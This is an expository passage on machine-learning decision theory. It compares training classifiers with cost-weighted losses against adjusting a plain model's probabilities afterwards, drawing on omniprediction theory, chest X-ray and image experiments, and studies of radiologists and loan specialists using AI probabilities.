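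Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a faint shadow on their X-rays, and 4 percent of those patients have pneumonia. Nobody without the shadow has it. If the model gives every patient a 2 percent chance of pneumonia and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital treats everyone, which produces 98 false alarms per 100 patients. Treating only the patients with the shadow would produce 48 and still miss no cases. No adjustment to the model's output can reproduce that rule, because the output is the same for every patient.

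A model can fail in the same way even if it has learned something useful. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, where the true probability is *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂). As on the spiral staircase, each threshold has its own best straight line, at a different angle. A linear model's contours are parallel, so moving its cut-off slides the line without turning it. Platt scaling and isotonic regression don't help, because they change the probability attached to each contour but not its direction.

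Pool Adjacent Violators, the standard algorithm for isotonic regression, recalibrates a model by starting with the observed rate at each predicted value and merging neighbours whose rates are in the wrong order. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) proves that the resulting curve does about as well for every decision task as any other adjustment that never reverses the model's ranking. One recalibration can therefore serve many hospitals, but it can't add distinctions that the model never learned.

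### Omnipredictors

Gopalan and colleagues define a stronger goal. An omnipredictor is a single predictor *f* that people can adjust afterwards to do well on any loss in a large family. Let *C* be a class of competing rules, such as all the linear models or small decision trees that an engineer might have trained. Then *f* is an omnipredictor for a family of losses if every loss ℓ in the family has an adjustment *k* such that

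average ℓ(*k*(*f*(*x*)), *y*) ≤ lowest average ℓ(*h*(*x*), *y*) for any rule *h* in *C*, plus ε,

where *x* is the X-ray, *y* is the true condition and ε is a small error. The adjustment takes only the printed probability and picks the action that would be best if that probability were true. For the hospital, this is just the decision threshold.

The guarantee is relative to *C*. Correcting the outputs after training will do almost as well as training a rule from *C* directly on the hospital's costs, even though nobody knew those costs during training.

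This is possible because the omnipredictor can be more complex than the rules it has to match. In the example with probabilities of 0.2, 3 and 6 percent, suppose *C* contains every rule that sorts the three types into two groups. The best rule for one hospital isolates the 0.2 percent type, and the best rule for the other isolates the 6 percent type. A predictor can match both rules if it gives each type its own probability, but not if it uses only two groups.

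### Multicalibration

The original way to build an omnipredictor uses multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 as a fairness requirement. A multicalibrated model is calibrated within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall. Among patients given a 2 percent probability of pneumonia, about 2 percent of the women should have it, as should about 2 percent of the smokers, and the same holds for each of the other groups.

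Gopalan and colleagues extend this from groups to any rule with a numerical output. They put patients who get the same prediction into one cell, and require the covariance between the rule's output and the true condition to be close to zero in every cell. So once we know the model's prediction, no rule in *C* adds much information about who is sick.

The proof that this gives an omnipredictor compares the model with a competing rule *h* inside one cell:

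1. The rule may recommend different actions for different patients. Replace its actions for the sick patients with their average, and do the same for the healthy patients. If the loss is convex, this can only help the rule.
2. Since the covariance is close to zero, the two averages are nearly the same. So the rule does little better than if it took a single action for the whole cell.
3. The best single action for the cell depends only on the share of its patients who are sick. The omnipredictor prints that share, and the adjustment picks that action.

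The rule therefore has almost no advantage in any cell. The argument works for every convex loss that doesn't change too steeply, including the hospital's costs at any ratio, as long as the hospital's action can be a number between 0 and 1.

The algorithm starts with all the patients in one cell and looks for a rule in *C* that covaries with illness there. In the shadow example, the covariance between the shadow and pneumonia is 0.5 × 0.04 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. The algorithm splits the cell on that rule, giving one cell where the probability of pneumonia is 4 percent and one where it is 0, and then searches each new cell. It stops when it finds no rule with a noticeable covariance. The result resembles a decision tree, except that branches can rejoin. If some rule in *C* classifies the cases fairly well, the search doesn't have to find the best rule at each step, only one that does slightly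 better than guessing.

This method trains the model to meet a condition rather than to minimize a particular loss, so the designer doesn't choose a mixture of thresholds. The designer still has to choose *C*, which determines which distinctions the model must learn.

### What it costs

The early methods needed enormous amounts of data. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) report in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* that a 2023 method needed a number of examples proportional to 1/ε¹⁰. Their method needs about 1/ε², nearly the same as for minimizing a single known loss.

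The improvement comes partly from treating losses as mixtures of threshold decisions. Any loss behaves like a proper loss once people adjust their actions optimally, and a proper loss is such a mixture. The predictor therefore doesn't need to be calibrated at every value it outputs, as long as its errors average about zero above and below each threshold and are uncorrelated with a set of tests built from the losses and the rules in *C*.

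| Task | Examples needed, roughly | Extra data to make the error ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Minimizing one known loss | 1/ε² | 100 times |
| Omniprediction, slow algorithm | 1/ε² | 100 times |
| Omniprediction, faster algorithm | 1/ε⁴ | 10,000 times |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 1,000 times |

The slow algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of rules in *C*, which makes it impractical if *C* contains neural networks. The faster one relies on existing software for finding the best rule in a class, and Okoroafor and colleagues leave open whether it could work with less data. Both produce randomized predictors, which pick one of many component models at random for each prediction. The same X-ray could therefore get different probabilities on different days, which might make a hospital uneasy.

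*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that about 1/ε³ examples are necessary and sufficient for multicalibration when the number of groups can grow as the error ε shrinks. For a fixed list of groups, 1/ε² is enough. Multicalibration thus requires more examples than omniprediction does.

Predicting several things at once is much harder. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) cites a result that the exponent rises from 3 for a single average to *d* + 2 for a list of *d* averages. For predicting fourteen diseases jointly, the exponent would be 16. These are worst-case rates, and a real dataset may need far fewer samples. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) extends omniprediction to more than two classes, but needs a new strategy because many properties of the two-class case no longer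 hold.

### What the guarantee leaves out

An omnipredictor is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the best rule in *C*, the set of rules it is compared with. If *C* contains only the rule about the faint shadow, a predictor that outputs 4 and 0 percent satisfies the guarantee, although a deep network might do far better.

Gopalan and colleagues show that a predictor multicalibrated for *C* can fail to be an omnipredictor for non-convex losses. It can also fail to match rules that apply a cut-off to a score in *C*, even though it matches weighted sums of those scores. Okoroafor and colleagues' method handles many non-convex losses but must search a larger class that includes such cut-offs. Both results require the loss to be a sum over individual patients. A hospital with ten free beds has a different kind of problem, because admitting one patient may mean turning another away.

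"Any later objective" is also limited to objectives about the outcome the model predicts, in the population it learned from. An omnipredictor for pneumonia can serve a hospital that changes how heavily it weighs false alarms, but not one that needs to know which strain a patient has or whether the patient would survive without treatment.

An ordinary network trained on log loss doesn't come with this guarantee. Gopalan and colleagues warn that fitting a standard model and then applying the right adjustment has no particularly strong guarantee when the model family doesn't include the true model. Autor and colleagues nevertheless recommend this procedure over weighted training. Omniprediction would support their recommendation only if *C* included the networks that weighted training produces and an engineer checked that none of those networks could still predict the unweighted network's errors.

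## Experiments that compare weighted training with later adjustment

The most direct way to test whether preferences belong in the loss is to train the same network with and without them and compare the results on new cases. Autor and colleagues did this with chest X-rays and everyday photographs. The networks trained without the preferences did better, but how much this proves depends on what the tests measure.

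### Internal and external alignment

Autor and colleagues judge weighted training by both the weighted loss, which they call internal alignment, and the human's utility, which they call external alignment.

For the internal test, they train one network on the weighted loss and another on ordinary log loss. They then convert the ordinary network's probabilities into the numbers that a weighted network should print. At 99 to 1, for example, a 10 percent probability of pneumonia becomes 91.7 percent. Weighted training fails the test if

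average *L*ʷ(*s*(*P*), *Y*) < average *L*ʷ(*P*ʷ, *Y*),

where *L*ʷ is the weighted loss, *P* is the ordinary network's output, *s* is the conversion, *P*ʷ is the weighted network's output and *Y* is the true condition. If the aligned learning premise were true, this would never happen, because the weighted network trained on *L*ʷ and the ordinary one didn't.

The external test uses the same two sets of numbers to diagnose patients. Each patient gets the diagnosis with the highest number, and weighted training fails the test if its diagnoses have the lower average utility. Autor and colleagues expected smaller differences on this test because changing a probability often doesn't change the diagnosis.

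A weighted network can fail the internal test without having learned less. The learning identity splits its average loss into the Bayes risk at its posteriors and the extra loss from outputs that differ from the best report. Because the test doesn't adjust the weighted network's outputs, this extra loss alone can make the network fail.

### Testing reports and learning separately

Caplin and colleagues had already devised a check for bad reporting, which they call loss calibration. An engineer takes all the patients to whom the network assigned a certain number and works out whether any other number would have given that group a lower average loss. The network is loss-calibrated if, for every number it assigns, no other number would have lowered the group's average loss.

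Suppose a network trained with 99-to-1 weights outputs 80 percent for 1,000 patients. That is the best output if about 39 of them have pneumonia. If 100 of them do, the network should have output 91.7 percent, so it fails the check for loss calibration. One line of code can fix this by replacing every 80 percent with 91.7 percent. For ordinary log loss, loss calibration is the same as calibration.

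The check works even when nobody can recover the posterior from the output. In the example of two pneumonia strains and one antibiotic, patients with different posteriors got the same weighted prediction. Autor and colleagues prove that any mixture of such patients should also get that prediction, so an engineer can compare the output with the best prediction for the group.

Once the reports are right, any remaining difference between networks comes from what they learned. Caplin and colleagues' networks passed the loss calibration check closely enough for this comparison. The networks trained with the mildest weights, 7 to 3, did best on all three weighted losses.

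Training at 7 to 3 instead of 99 to 1 had only a small advantage, lowering the average loss at 99 to 1 by 0.00005. About 1.27 percent of the X-rays carried the pneumonia label, and a network that used only this rate would have an average loss of about 0.0154 at 99 to 1. The advantage was about 3 percent of the total improvement that training made over that baseline.

Small differences also explain why the evidence that training balances losses against learning costs was so fragile. If the networks trained at 7 to 3 and 9 to 1 swapped losses, the loss would rise by 2.548 hundred-thousandths on one measure and fall by 2.529 hundred-thousandths on the other. The total would therefore rise, as the theory requires, but by less than 1 percent of either change, so resampling the patients could easily reverse the result.

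Gans's spread-curve test specifically checks the contraction theory. It plots the average amount by which a model's calibrated probabilities exceed each cut-off. If two equally common groups have probabilities of 5 and 25 percent, the average excess over a 10 percent cut-off is 7.5 percentage points. If weighting contracts those probabilities to 12 and 18 percent, the average excess falls to 5 points. At a 20 percent cut-off, it falls from 2.5 points to zero. Gans would take systematic crossings of two models' curves as evidence against contraction, but isolated crossings could be due to chance, especially at cut-offs that few patients' probabilities exceed.

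Autor and colleagues report losses and utilities rather than spread curves, but an engineer could draw the curves for their networks using the pneumonia probability alone. A clear crossing would refute contraction, but curves that didn't cross wouldn't establish it, because the networks also learn about other diseases. The results of Caplin and colleagues offer some indirect support for contraction. A contraction makes a model worse on every proper loss and every class-weighted version of it, and their heavily weighted networks were worse on all three losses they tried, but three losses can't cover every cut-off.

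### The X-ray and photograph experiments

For the X-ray experiments, Autor and colleagues used 91,324 images, each with a single label, either one of fourteen diseases or "no finding". They kept 70 percent for training, 20 percent for testing and 10 percent for deciding when to cut the learning rate. In each of four experiments, they gave a different condition 99 times the weight of every other condition: pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung) and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). In a fifth, they weighted each condition in inverse proportion to its frequency.

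Restricting the data to images with a single label removed most of the pneumonia cases. The full dataset has roughly 1,400 images labelled with pneumonia, but most of them also have other labels. Around 270 pneumonia images remain, about 0.3 percent of the restricted dataset.

The photograph experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images sorted into 10 and 100 categories. The model was an 86-million-parameter vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It had already been trained on a much larger set of photographs and needed only further training on the new categories. Autor and colleagues gave the 99-to-1 weight to the category that was hardest for the model, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

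They ran each procedure five times. The table gives the averages. Lower is better for the weighted loss, and higher is better for utility.

| What the weights favour | Weighted loss: weighted training | Weighted loss: adjusted afterwards | Utility: weighted training | Utility: adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
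| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Rare conditions (inverse frequency) | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Weighted training failed the internal test on all seven tasks. For pneumonia, later adjustment lowered the weighted loss by 7 percent and stayed ahead after every pass through the data in every run. On six of the seven tasks, the worst of the five adjusted runs beat the best of the five weighted runs. If the two procedures were equally good, this would happen by chance on a given task about once in 252 times. On the seventh task, infiltration, the gap was only 1.4 percent and the runs overlapped.

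The external results are weaker. Utility rose by 5.8 percent for pneumonia and 2.3 percent for pneumothorax, but for cardiomegaly and infiltration the averages were identical to three decimal places. For cats, the loss fell by 27 percent while utility rose by 0.1 percent.

### Why the utilities barely moved

The 99-to-1 preference itself leaves little room to improve some of these decisions. About 10.5 percent of the X-rays show infiltration, so at 99 to 1, a system that diagnosed infiltration in everyone without looking at the images would get 92 percent of the highest possible utility. A better-informed system should change that diagnosis only when some other condition is at least 99 times as likely. This is true for few patients, so a network could learn much more about infiltration without changing many diagnoses.

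Cats are a tenth of the dataset, so a system that always answered "cat" would score 0.917 out of 1. The network was already so good that both procedures scored close to the maximum. The adjusted network had a lower loss because it assigned better probabilities, but nearly all its answers stayed the same.

Pneumonia is rare enough for learning to matter, and utility rose more on it than on any other X-ray task. Its measurement is also the least reliable. The test set contains about 18,000 images, of which about 55 should show pneumonia. Those 55 account for 23 percent of the available utility, so a few of them can noticeably change the average. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that this measure depends heavily on single observations. Repeating the training five times shows how much the result varies with the randomness in training, but it doesn't make up for the small number of patients with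 pneumonia.

The external test matters most to a hospital. The internal results are still useful because other hospitals with different cost ratios can use a network that has learned more. But a 27 percent fall in a loss of 0.033 is a much smaller benefit than it sounds if the decisions hardly change.

### Weaknesses in the design

Autor and colleagues tested the network on the test images after every pass through the X-rays, or after every 100 training steps for the photographs, and reported the best result from each run. A hospital couldn't do this, because it has to choose a version of the network before new patients arrive. Picking the best of many noisy results makes both procedures look better than they are. It probably helps the more erratic procedure most, which may well be weighted training, because a few heavily weighted images dominate the gradient. For the pneumonia loss, the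 choice of pass can't explain adjustment's lead, because adjustment was ahead after every pass.

The choice matters more for utility. The version of the network with the lowest weighted loss did not always have the highest utility, and the table lists the best value of each. The 0.749 and 0.309 for pneumonia may therefore come from different stages of training, and a hospital using a single network might not get both.

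Apart from the inverse-frequency weights, the experiments used a single, extreme ratio of 99 to 1, and the theory predicts less distortion from milder preferences. Caplin and colleagues did vary the ratio. Raising the training weights from 7-to-3 to 9-to-1 increased the 9-to-1 loss by 0.00003, and raising them again to 99-to-1 added another 0.0001. A designer who thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm can't assume that weighting would do as much damage as it did in these experiments.

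The training settings may also have favoured the unweighted loss. Autor and colleagues scaled the weights so that both losses started at a similar size, but otherwise kept the settings earlier engineers had chosen. For the photographs, those settings came from training without class weights. Adjusting the learning rate and other settings to suit weighted training might close some of the gap.

Finally, the comparison adjusts only one of the networks. Autor and colleagues compared single runs instead of averaging many networks, and single deep networks are often overconfident. Overconfidence would hurt both networks, but not necessarily equally. A cleaner test would fit a recalibration curve to each network on separate images before comparing them, so that the remaining difference would reflect learning.

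### Whether weighting only adds noise

Weighted training could also do worse because a few heavily weighted images make its estimates noisier. Autor and colleagues point out that unweighted networks do worse than weighted ones if nobody adjusts their outputs but, as explained earlier, the noise explanation also predicts this.

Comparing the X-ray tasks is more informative. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted images that would give about the same precision as the weighted ones. The next table shows this size as a share of the actual sample, calculated from how common each condition is.

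| Favoured condition | Share of images | Effective sample | Fall in weighted loss from adjusting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| Cardiomegaly | 1.2% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Pneumothorax | 2.4% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Infiltration | 10.5% | 12.4% | 1.4% |

Weighting did the least harm for infiltration, where it also wastes the least data, as we would expect if noise were the main problem. The incentive explanation seems to predict the opposite, because weights flatten the learning incentive most at higher probabilities, and patients are much more likely to have infiltration than pneumonia. But the evidence is weak. The order of the other three conditions by harm doesn't match their effective sample sizes. A flat loss also makes any harm from weighting harder to detect, so a network could learn much less about infiltration and still show only a small gap.

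The contrast between the two sets of X-ray experiments also fits the noise explanation. Autor and colleagues note that the earlier work on pneumonia alone found statistically significant but economically small effects. They suggest that the harm grows with the complexity of the problem, since their own networks sorted patients among fifteen conditions instead of two. That may be right, but the experiments differ in three other ways, any of which could have made the earlier effects smaller. Caplin and colleagues averaged 96 networks for each image, which removes much of the random variation between training runs. They also had about five times as many pneumonia images, and their mildest weights were 7 to 3 rather than equal.

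Experiments with more training data would help separate the explanations. Noise should fade as the training set grows, while a weak incentive should persist if network size or training length limits learning. If noise is the cause, a hospital with many thousands of pneumonia images could use weights with little downside.

### When the weights wear off

Class weights can lose their effect on a network as training continues. The experiments in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights had a large effect on how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they no longer had a clear effect on networks trained without regularization. The same thing happened with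 a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning.

By then, the differently weighted networks mostly agreed about individual images as well. On average, 82 percent of the 17 weightings gave an image the same label. Networks that differed only in their random starting points agreed 78 percent of the time. The comparison makes agreement among the weighted networks look slightly higher than it should, because each weighting's label was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some random disagreement.

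The math of log loss helps explain this. Suppose a network classifies every training image correctly, and let *m* be the distance between an image's raw score and the cut-off. When *m* is large, the loss on that image is roughly e^(−*m*). Multiplying the loss by 256 gives e^(5.5 − *m*), which has the same effect as moving the score 5.5 units closer to the cut-off. This shift matters a lot when *m* is 2. But increasing *m* always lowers the loss, so without regularization *m* keeps growing, and the fixed shift matters less and less.

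For linear classifiers, Soudry and colleagues had found in 2017 that training approaches the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. A penalty on large parameters stops the scores from growing, so the weights keep some of their effect. Dropout, a form of regularization that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't penalize large parameters and didn't preserve the effect.

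This is a problem for a hospital that relies on a weighted loss and a cut-off of one half. How readily its network recommends treatment depends on the regularization and the number of training passes as well as on the factor of 99. Early in training, the network might recommend treatment for anyone with a 1 percent chance of pneumonia, but by the end it might recommend sending many of them home. An engineer wouldn't notice this from the loss formula alone, but a loss calibration check on new patients would reveal it. Ex post correction puts the factor of 99 in the threshold, which further training doesn't change, although overtraining can still make the probabilities inaccurate.

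These findings are compatible with the X-ray results. The X-ray networks used batch normalization, which preserves some of the effect of weights, and they did best within the first ten passes. Later theory also allows for weights to matter when training stops early. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the weights' effect on performance then depends partly on how they change the gap between the classes and partly on how well they match the training data to the population where the model will be used.

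### Corrections for rare diseases

Medical researchers have studied a closely related practice, reweighting or resampling data when a disease is rare. It is popular partly because a model that predicts "healthy" for everyone can have deceptively high accuracy.

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues used simulations to test class imbalance corrections in logistic regression in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022). According to *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which examines the same question for published clinical models, oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE all led to poor calibration, with strongly overestimated probabilities for the rare outcome. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues extended the simulations to several machine-learning methods in *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (2025). Models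 trained without a correction were always at least as well calibrated as those trained with oversampling or undersampling.

Rebalancing the classes inflates the reports even when the posteriors stay the same, so the overestimates are not evidence that the models learned less. It is more serious that recalibration couldn't always repair the corrected models. Carriero and colleagues conclude that correcting for imbalance is not always necessary and may harm models that need to give reliable risks for individuals. But recalibration can also fail because there are too few held-out patients with the disease or because the chosen curve has the wrong shape, so these failures don't show that the corrections destroyed information. Researchers could measure the information directly by comparing the models' spread curves after a flexible recalibration on plenty of data.

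The clinical results favour adjusting the outputs after training because a clinic can lower the threshold on an ordinary model and still have probabilities that doctors can use. Resampling the data distorts those probabilities, so the clinic has to correct them before telling patients their risk.

### Costs that vary from case to case

Earlier work on misclassification costs found less reason to prefer either approach. Autor and colleagues cite *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, a 2022 comparison by Vanderschueren and colleagues, as concluding that including costs matters more than whether they enter during training or at classification. The equivalence result predicts this if models learn roughly the same amount under both approaches.

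Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, reached a similar result for costs that differ from one example to the next. One of their tasks is to predict whether a person's systolic blood pressure is above 130, the guideline threshold for hypertension, from facts such as age and body mass index. The cost of a mistake is the distance from the threshold, so it is 1 for a person at 131 and 50 for someone at 180. In another task, human annotators vote on whether an online comment is toxic. A formula turns the votes into costs, and a mistake on a comment with a 10–0 vote has about seven times the cost of a mistake on one with a 6–4 vote.

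The measure for each model is its normalized excess cost, which is the total cost of the examples it gets wrong divided by the total cost of all the examples. Random guessing scores 50 percent on average. The table shows results for three of the methods compared, averaged over ten runs. One ignores costs, one multiplies each example's training loss by its cost, and one trains normally and then applies a threshold based on Elkan's formula.

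| Task | Costs ignored | Costs in the training loss | Costs in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 1.76% | 1.79% | 1.77% |
| High blood pressure | 14.83% | 14.46% | 15.29% |
| Injured turkeys | 4.16% | 3.55% | 3.67% |
| Wild or cultivated plants | 10.39% | 11.08% | 10.38% |
| Synthetic data | 0.50% | 0.40% | 0.56% |

Neither way of using the costs is consistently better. On the blood pressure, turkey and plant tasks, the 95 percent intervals for the two cost-sensitive methods overlap, and on the comments the difference is tiny. Training weights clearly helped only on the synthetic data, where Kang and Mussmann had made the costs almost perfectly predictable from the features. They suggest that weighting is useful to the extent that a model can predict which examples have high misclassification costs. That would also explain why weighting often makes little difference, since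 ordinary training already gets most of the high-cost examples right. The toxic comment model misclassified 5.3 percent of the comments, which accounted for only 1.8 percent of the total cost.

A threshold is also harder to use here than in the hospital. The hospital knows before it sees a patient that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. In the blood pressure task, nobody knows how bad a mistake is until someone measures the blood pressure. The probability of hypertension isn't enough to find the best decision, because the model also needs to predict how far above or below 130 the person is likely to be.

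Kang and Mussmann also trained models to predict the signed distance from the threshold, then classified by whether the prediction was positive. On the synthetic data, this cut the excess cost to 0.26 percent, compared with 0.40 percent from weighting. On the real data, it performed about as well as ordinary training. For blood pressure, this method is close to ex post correction, because a clinic that sets its threshold at 140 can also use a model that predicts the reading itself.

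How much of the network was trained mattered more than whether the costs were applied during training or afterward. For the image tasks in the table, the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of a fixed network. When they trained the whole network on the turkey images without using the costs, the excess cost fell from 4.16 to 2.27 percent, a larger improvement than any cost-sensitive method achieved with the fixed network. On the plant images, weighting raised the excess cost from 10.39 to 11.08 percent with the fixed network but lowered it from 9.34 to 8.77 percent when the whole network was trained, possibly because the network learned features that helped to predict the costs.

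## When people have to apply the correction themselves

Ex post correction requires software or a person to turn a probability into an action. In many hospitals, banks and courts, a person does this. The separation theorem assumes that this person understands the probability and picks the best action without effort. If people use probabilities badly, they might make better decisions with a less informative model that leaves them less to do.

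### Radiologists with AI probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) tested how well experts use such probabilities. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. They gave a probability for each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They always saw the X-ray, but the experiment varied whether they also saw the patient's clinical history and the probabilities from CheXpert, a neural network that uses only the image.

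Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients each, 15 under each of the four combinations of information. Another 33 read all 60 of their patients once under each combination, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. Accuracy in this study means agreement with the reference diagnoses of five chest specialists.

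CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Showing them its probabilities didn't improve their accuracy on average, but showing them the clinical history did. The radiologists' own probabilities moved about 18 percent closer to CheXpert's, so they hadn't ignored it. Its help made them more accurate when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

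Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its probability as independent of their own judgement, although both came from the same image. The model that best fits their behaviour is roughly

log-odds with AI = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × AI's evidence,

where the AI's evidence is the log-odds of its probability minus the log-odds of the base rate.

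Suppose the base rate is 10 percent, a radiologist's own probability is 27 percent, and the AI gives 30 percent because of a shadow the radiologist has already taken into account. The AI has added no new information, so the probability should stay at 27 percent, but the formula raises it to 37 percent. The radiologists' recommendations implied that a typical radiologist considered a miss twice as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold for ordering a follow-up at 33 percent. At 37 percent, this radiologist would order an unnecessary follow-up. Giving the AI too little weight can't cause this kind of harm by itself, because it only makes a correct adjustment too small.

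Gans cites the study as evidence that people don't automatically turn calibrated probabilities into the best actions. That is a fair reading, but the radiologists' mistakes were in how they formed their beliefs, before they applied any threshold. Putting a factor of 99 in the training loss wouldn't stop them from counting the same evidence twice.

### Dividing the cases

Agarwal and colleagues recommend giving most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without its help. The best division also depends on how much a mistake costs. For airspace opacity (a hazy area in the lung), if a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient and a miss costs less than $100, the AI should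 decide almost every case. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should take part in 51 percent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's probability.

The experiment didn't test whether longer training or regular feedback would correct the mistakes. About 48 percent of the radiologists did improve with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin in which people with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

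In a follow-up, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a different setting, where members of the public judged whether statements were true. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases. Showing people the AI's probability estimates on those cases made almost no further difference. These participants also gave the AI too little weight, but mainly because they were overconfident in their own information.

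Whether people should overrule a model depends on what information they have that the model lacks. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) found that 90 percent of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations.

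When the AI decides a case alone, ex post correction works as the theory assumes, because software applies the threshold. It is harder to know what to do when a person has to decide.

### The price of attention

Gans models the burden on that person as a cost of attention. The user can ignore the model and act on the base rate, or can study its output, choose the best action and pay λ for each bit of information. The amount of information is

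*I* = *h*(base rate) − average of *h*(*Q*),

where *Q* is the posterior and *h*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) measures the uncertainty left at a posterior of *q*. A more informative model leads to better decisions but takes more effort to use.

His Theorem 3 compares a plain model with a less informative one that has preferences in its loss. If the user would consult either model, the one with embedded preferences is better exactly when

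λ × (bits saved) > value of the information lost.

The simpler model can also do better because, at some prices, a user would consult it but ignore the plain model.

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 4, so the hospital should treat patients whose risk is above 20 percent. The plain model sorts patients into four equal groups with risks of 1, 9, 30 and 60 percent. The model with embedded preferences learns only two equal groups, with risks of 7 and 43 percent. Expected harm per patient is 0.375 with the plain model and 0.425 with the embedded one, but the plain model requires the doctor to process 0.219 bits per patient instead of 0.135. Embedding is therefore better if processing each bit counts as more than about 0.60 units of harm, which is the difference in expected harm divided by the difference in bits.

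The figures in the table are the harm plus the cost of attention. A doctor who ignores the model treats everyone, for a total of 0.75. In the last column, the hospital keeps the plain model but shows the doctor only whether a patient is in the lower two groups or the upper two.

| Price per bit | Plain model, all four probabilities | Preferences in the loss | Plain model, two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
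| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.75 (ignored) | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.75 (ignored) | 0.75 (ignored) | 0.75 (ignored) |

Embedding does well here because most of the detail it discards was useless to the doctor, who would make the same decision for patients at 30 and 60 percent. It can't beat the plain model in the earlier example, where the plain model separated patients at 5 and 25 percent and a contraction moved them to 9 and 21 percent. That contraction loses 0.1 in value and saves only 0.040 bits, so to make up for the loss, each bit of attention would have to take away about 2.5 in value. But the doctor would ignore both models if each bit took away more than 2.05.

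The theorem leaves out one benefit that Gans claims for embedding. He writes in his abstract that embedding can do better by "automating threshold computation", but in his formal model the user still works out the best action, and the model penalizes only the amount of information.

### Simplifying the display instead of the model

Gans himself raises the main objection to his argument. The theorem assumes that users must use the output as given. If they could discard unwanted detail without effort, a more informative model could never be worse for them. A designer can discard it for them by training the model without preferences and then showing only risk bands or a recommendation.

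The table mostly supports this reply. The two bands lead to the same treatments as the full probabilities and take less attention. They do worse than embedding only at a price of 2, because the formula counts a more accurate message as taking more attention. Even at that price, the hospital could match the embedded model by randomly putting 5 percent of each group in the wrong band, but no sensible hospital would do that. The word "treat" takes about the same effort to read however reliable it is, so this exception probably reflects the formula more than how doctors read.

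*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested simplified output on 149 US loan specialists who averaged 12 years' experience. Each specialist decided 50 real loan applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. Wrongly approving a loan and wrongly rejecting one cost them the same, so the right rule was to approve loans with more than a 50 percent chance of repayment.

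| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's probability | 70% |
| Whether it was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 67% |

The yes-or-no message at 50 percent beat the full probability, although it contained less information. It also saved about three seconds per application. Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute the gain to how a message groups cases. A specialist who gives the AI too little weight might reject an applicant with a 55 percent chance of repaying. A "yes" groups that applicant with others at 80 or 90 percent, which makes approval more likely. In their theory, the best cut-off is close to the ordinary decision threshold, the one a rational person would use with only the AI's score. The messages at 30 and 70 percent were no better than having no AI.

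The specialists mostly approved applicants they thought were more than 50 percent likely to repay and rejected the rest, so their errors again came from their beliefs. We can't infer from this whether people would apply a 1 percent threshold as reliably.

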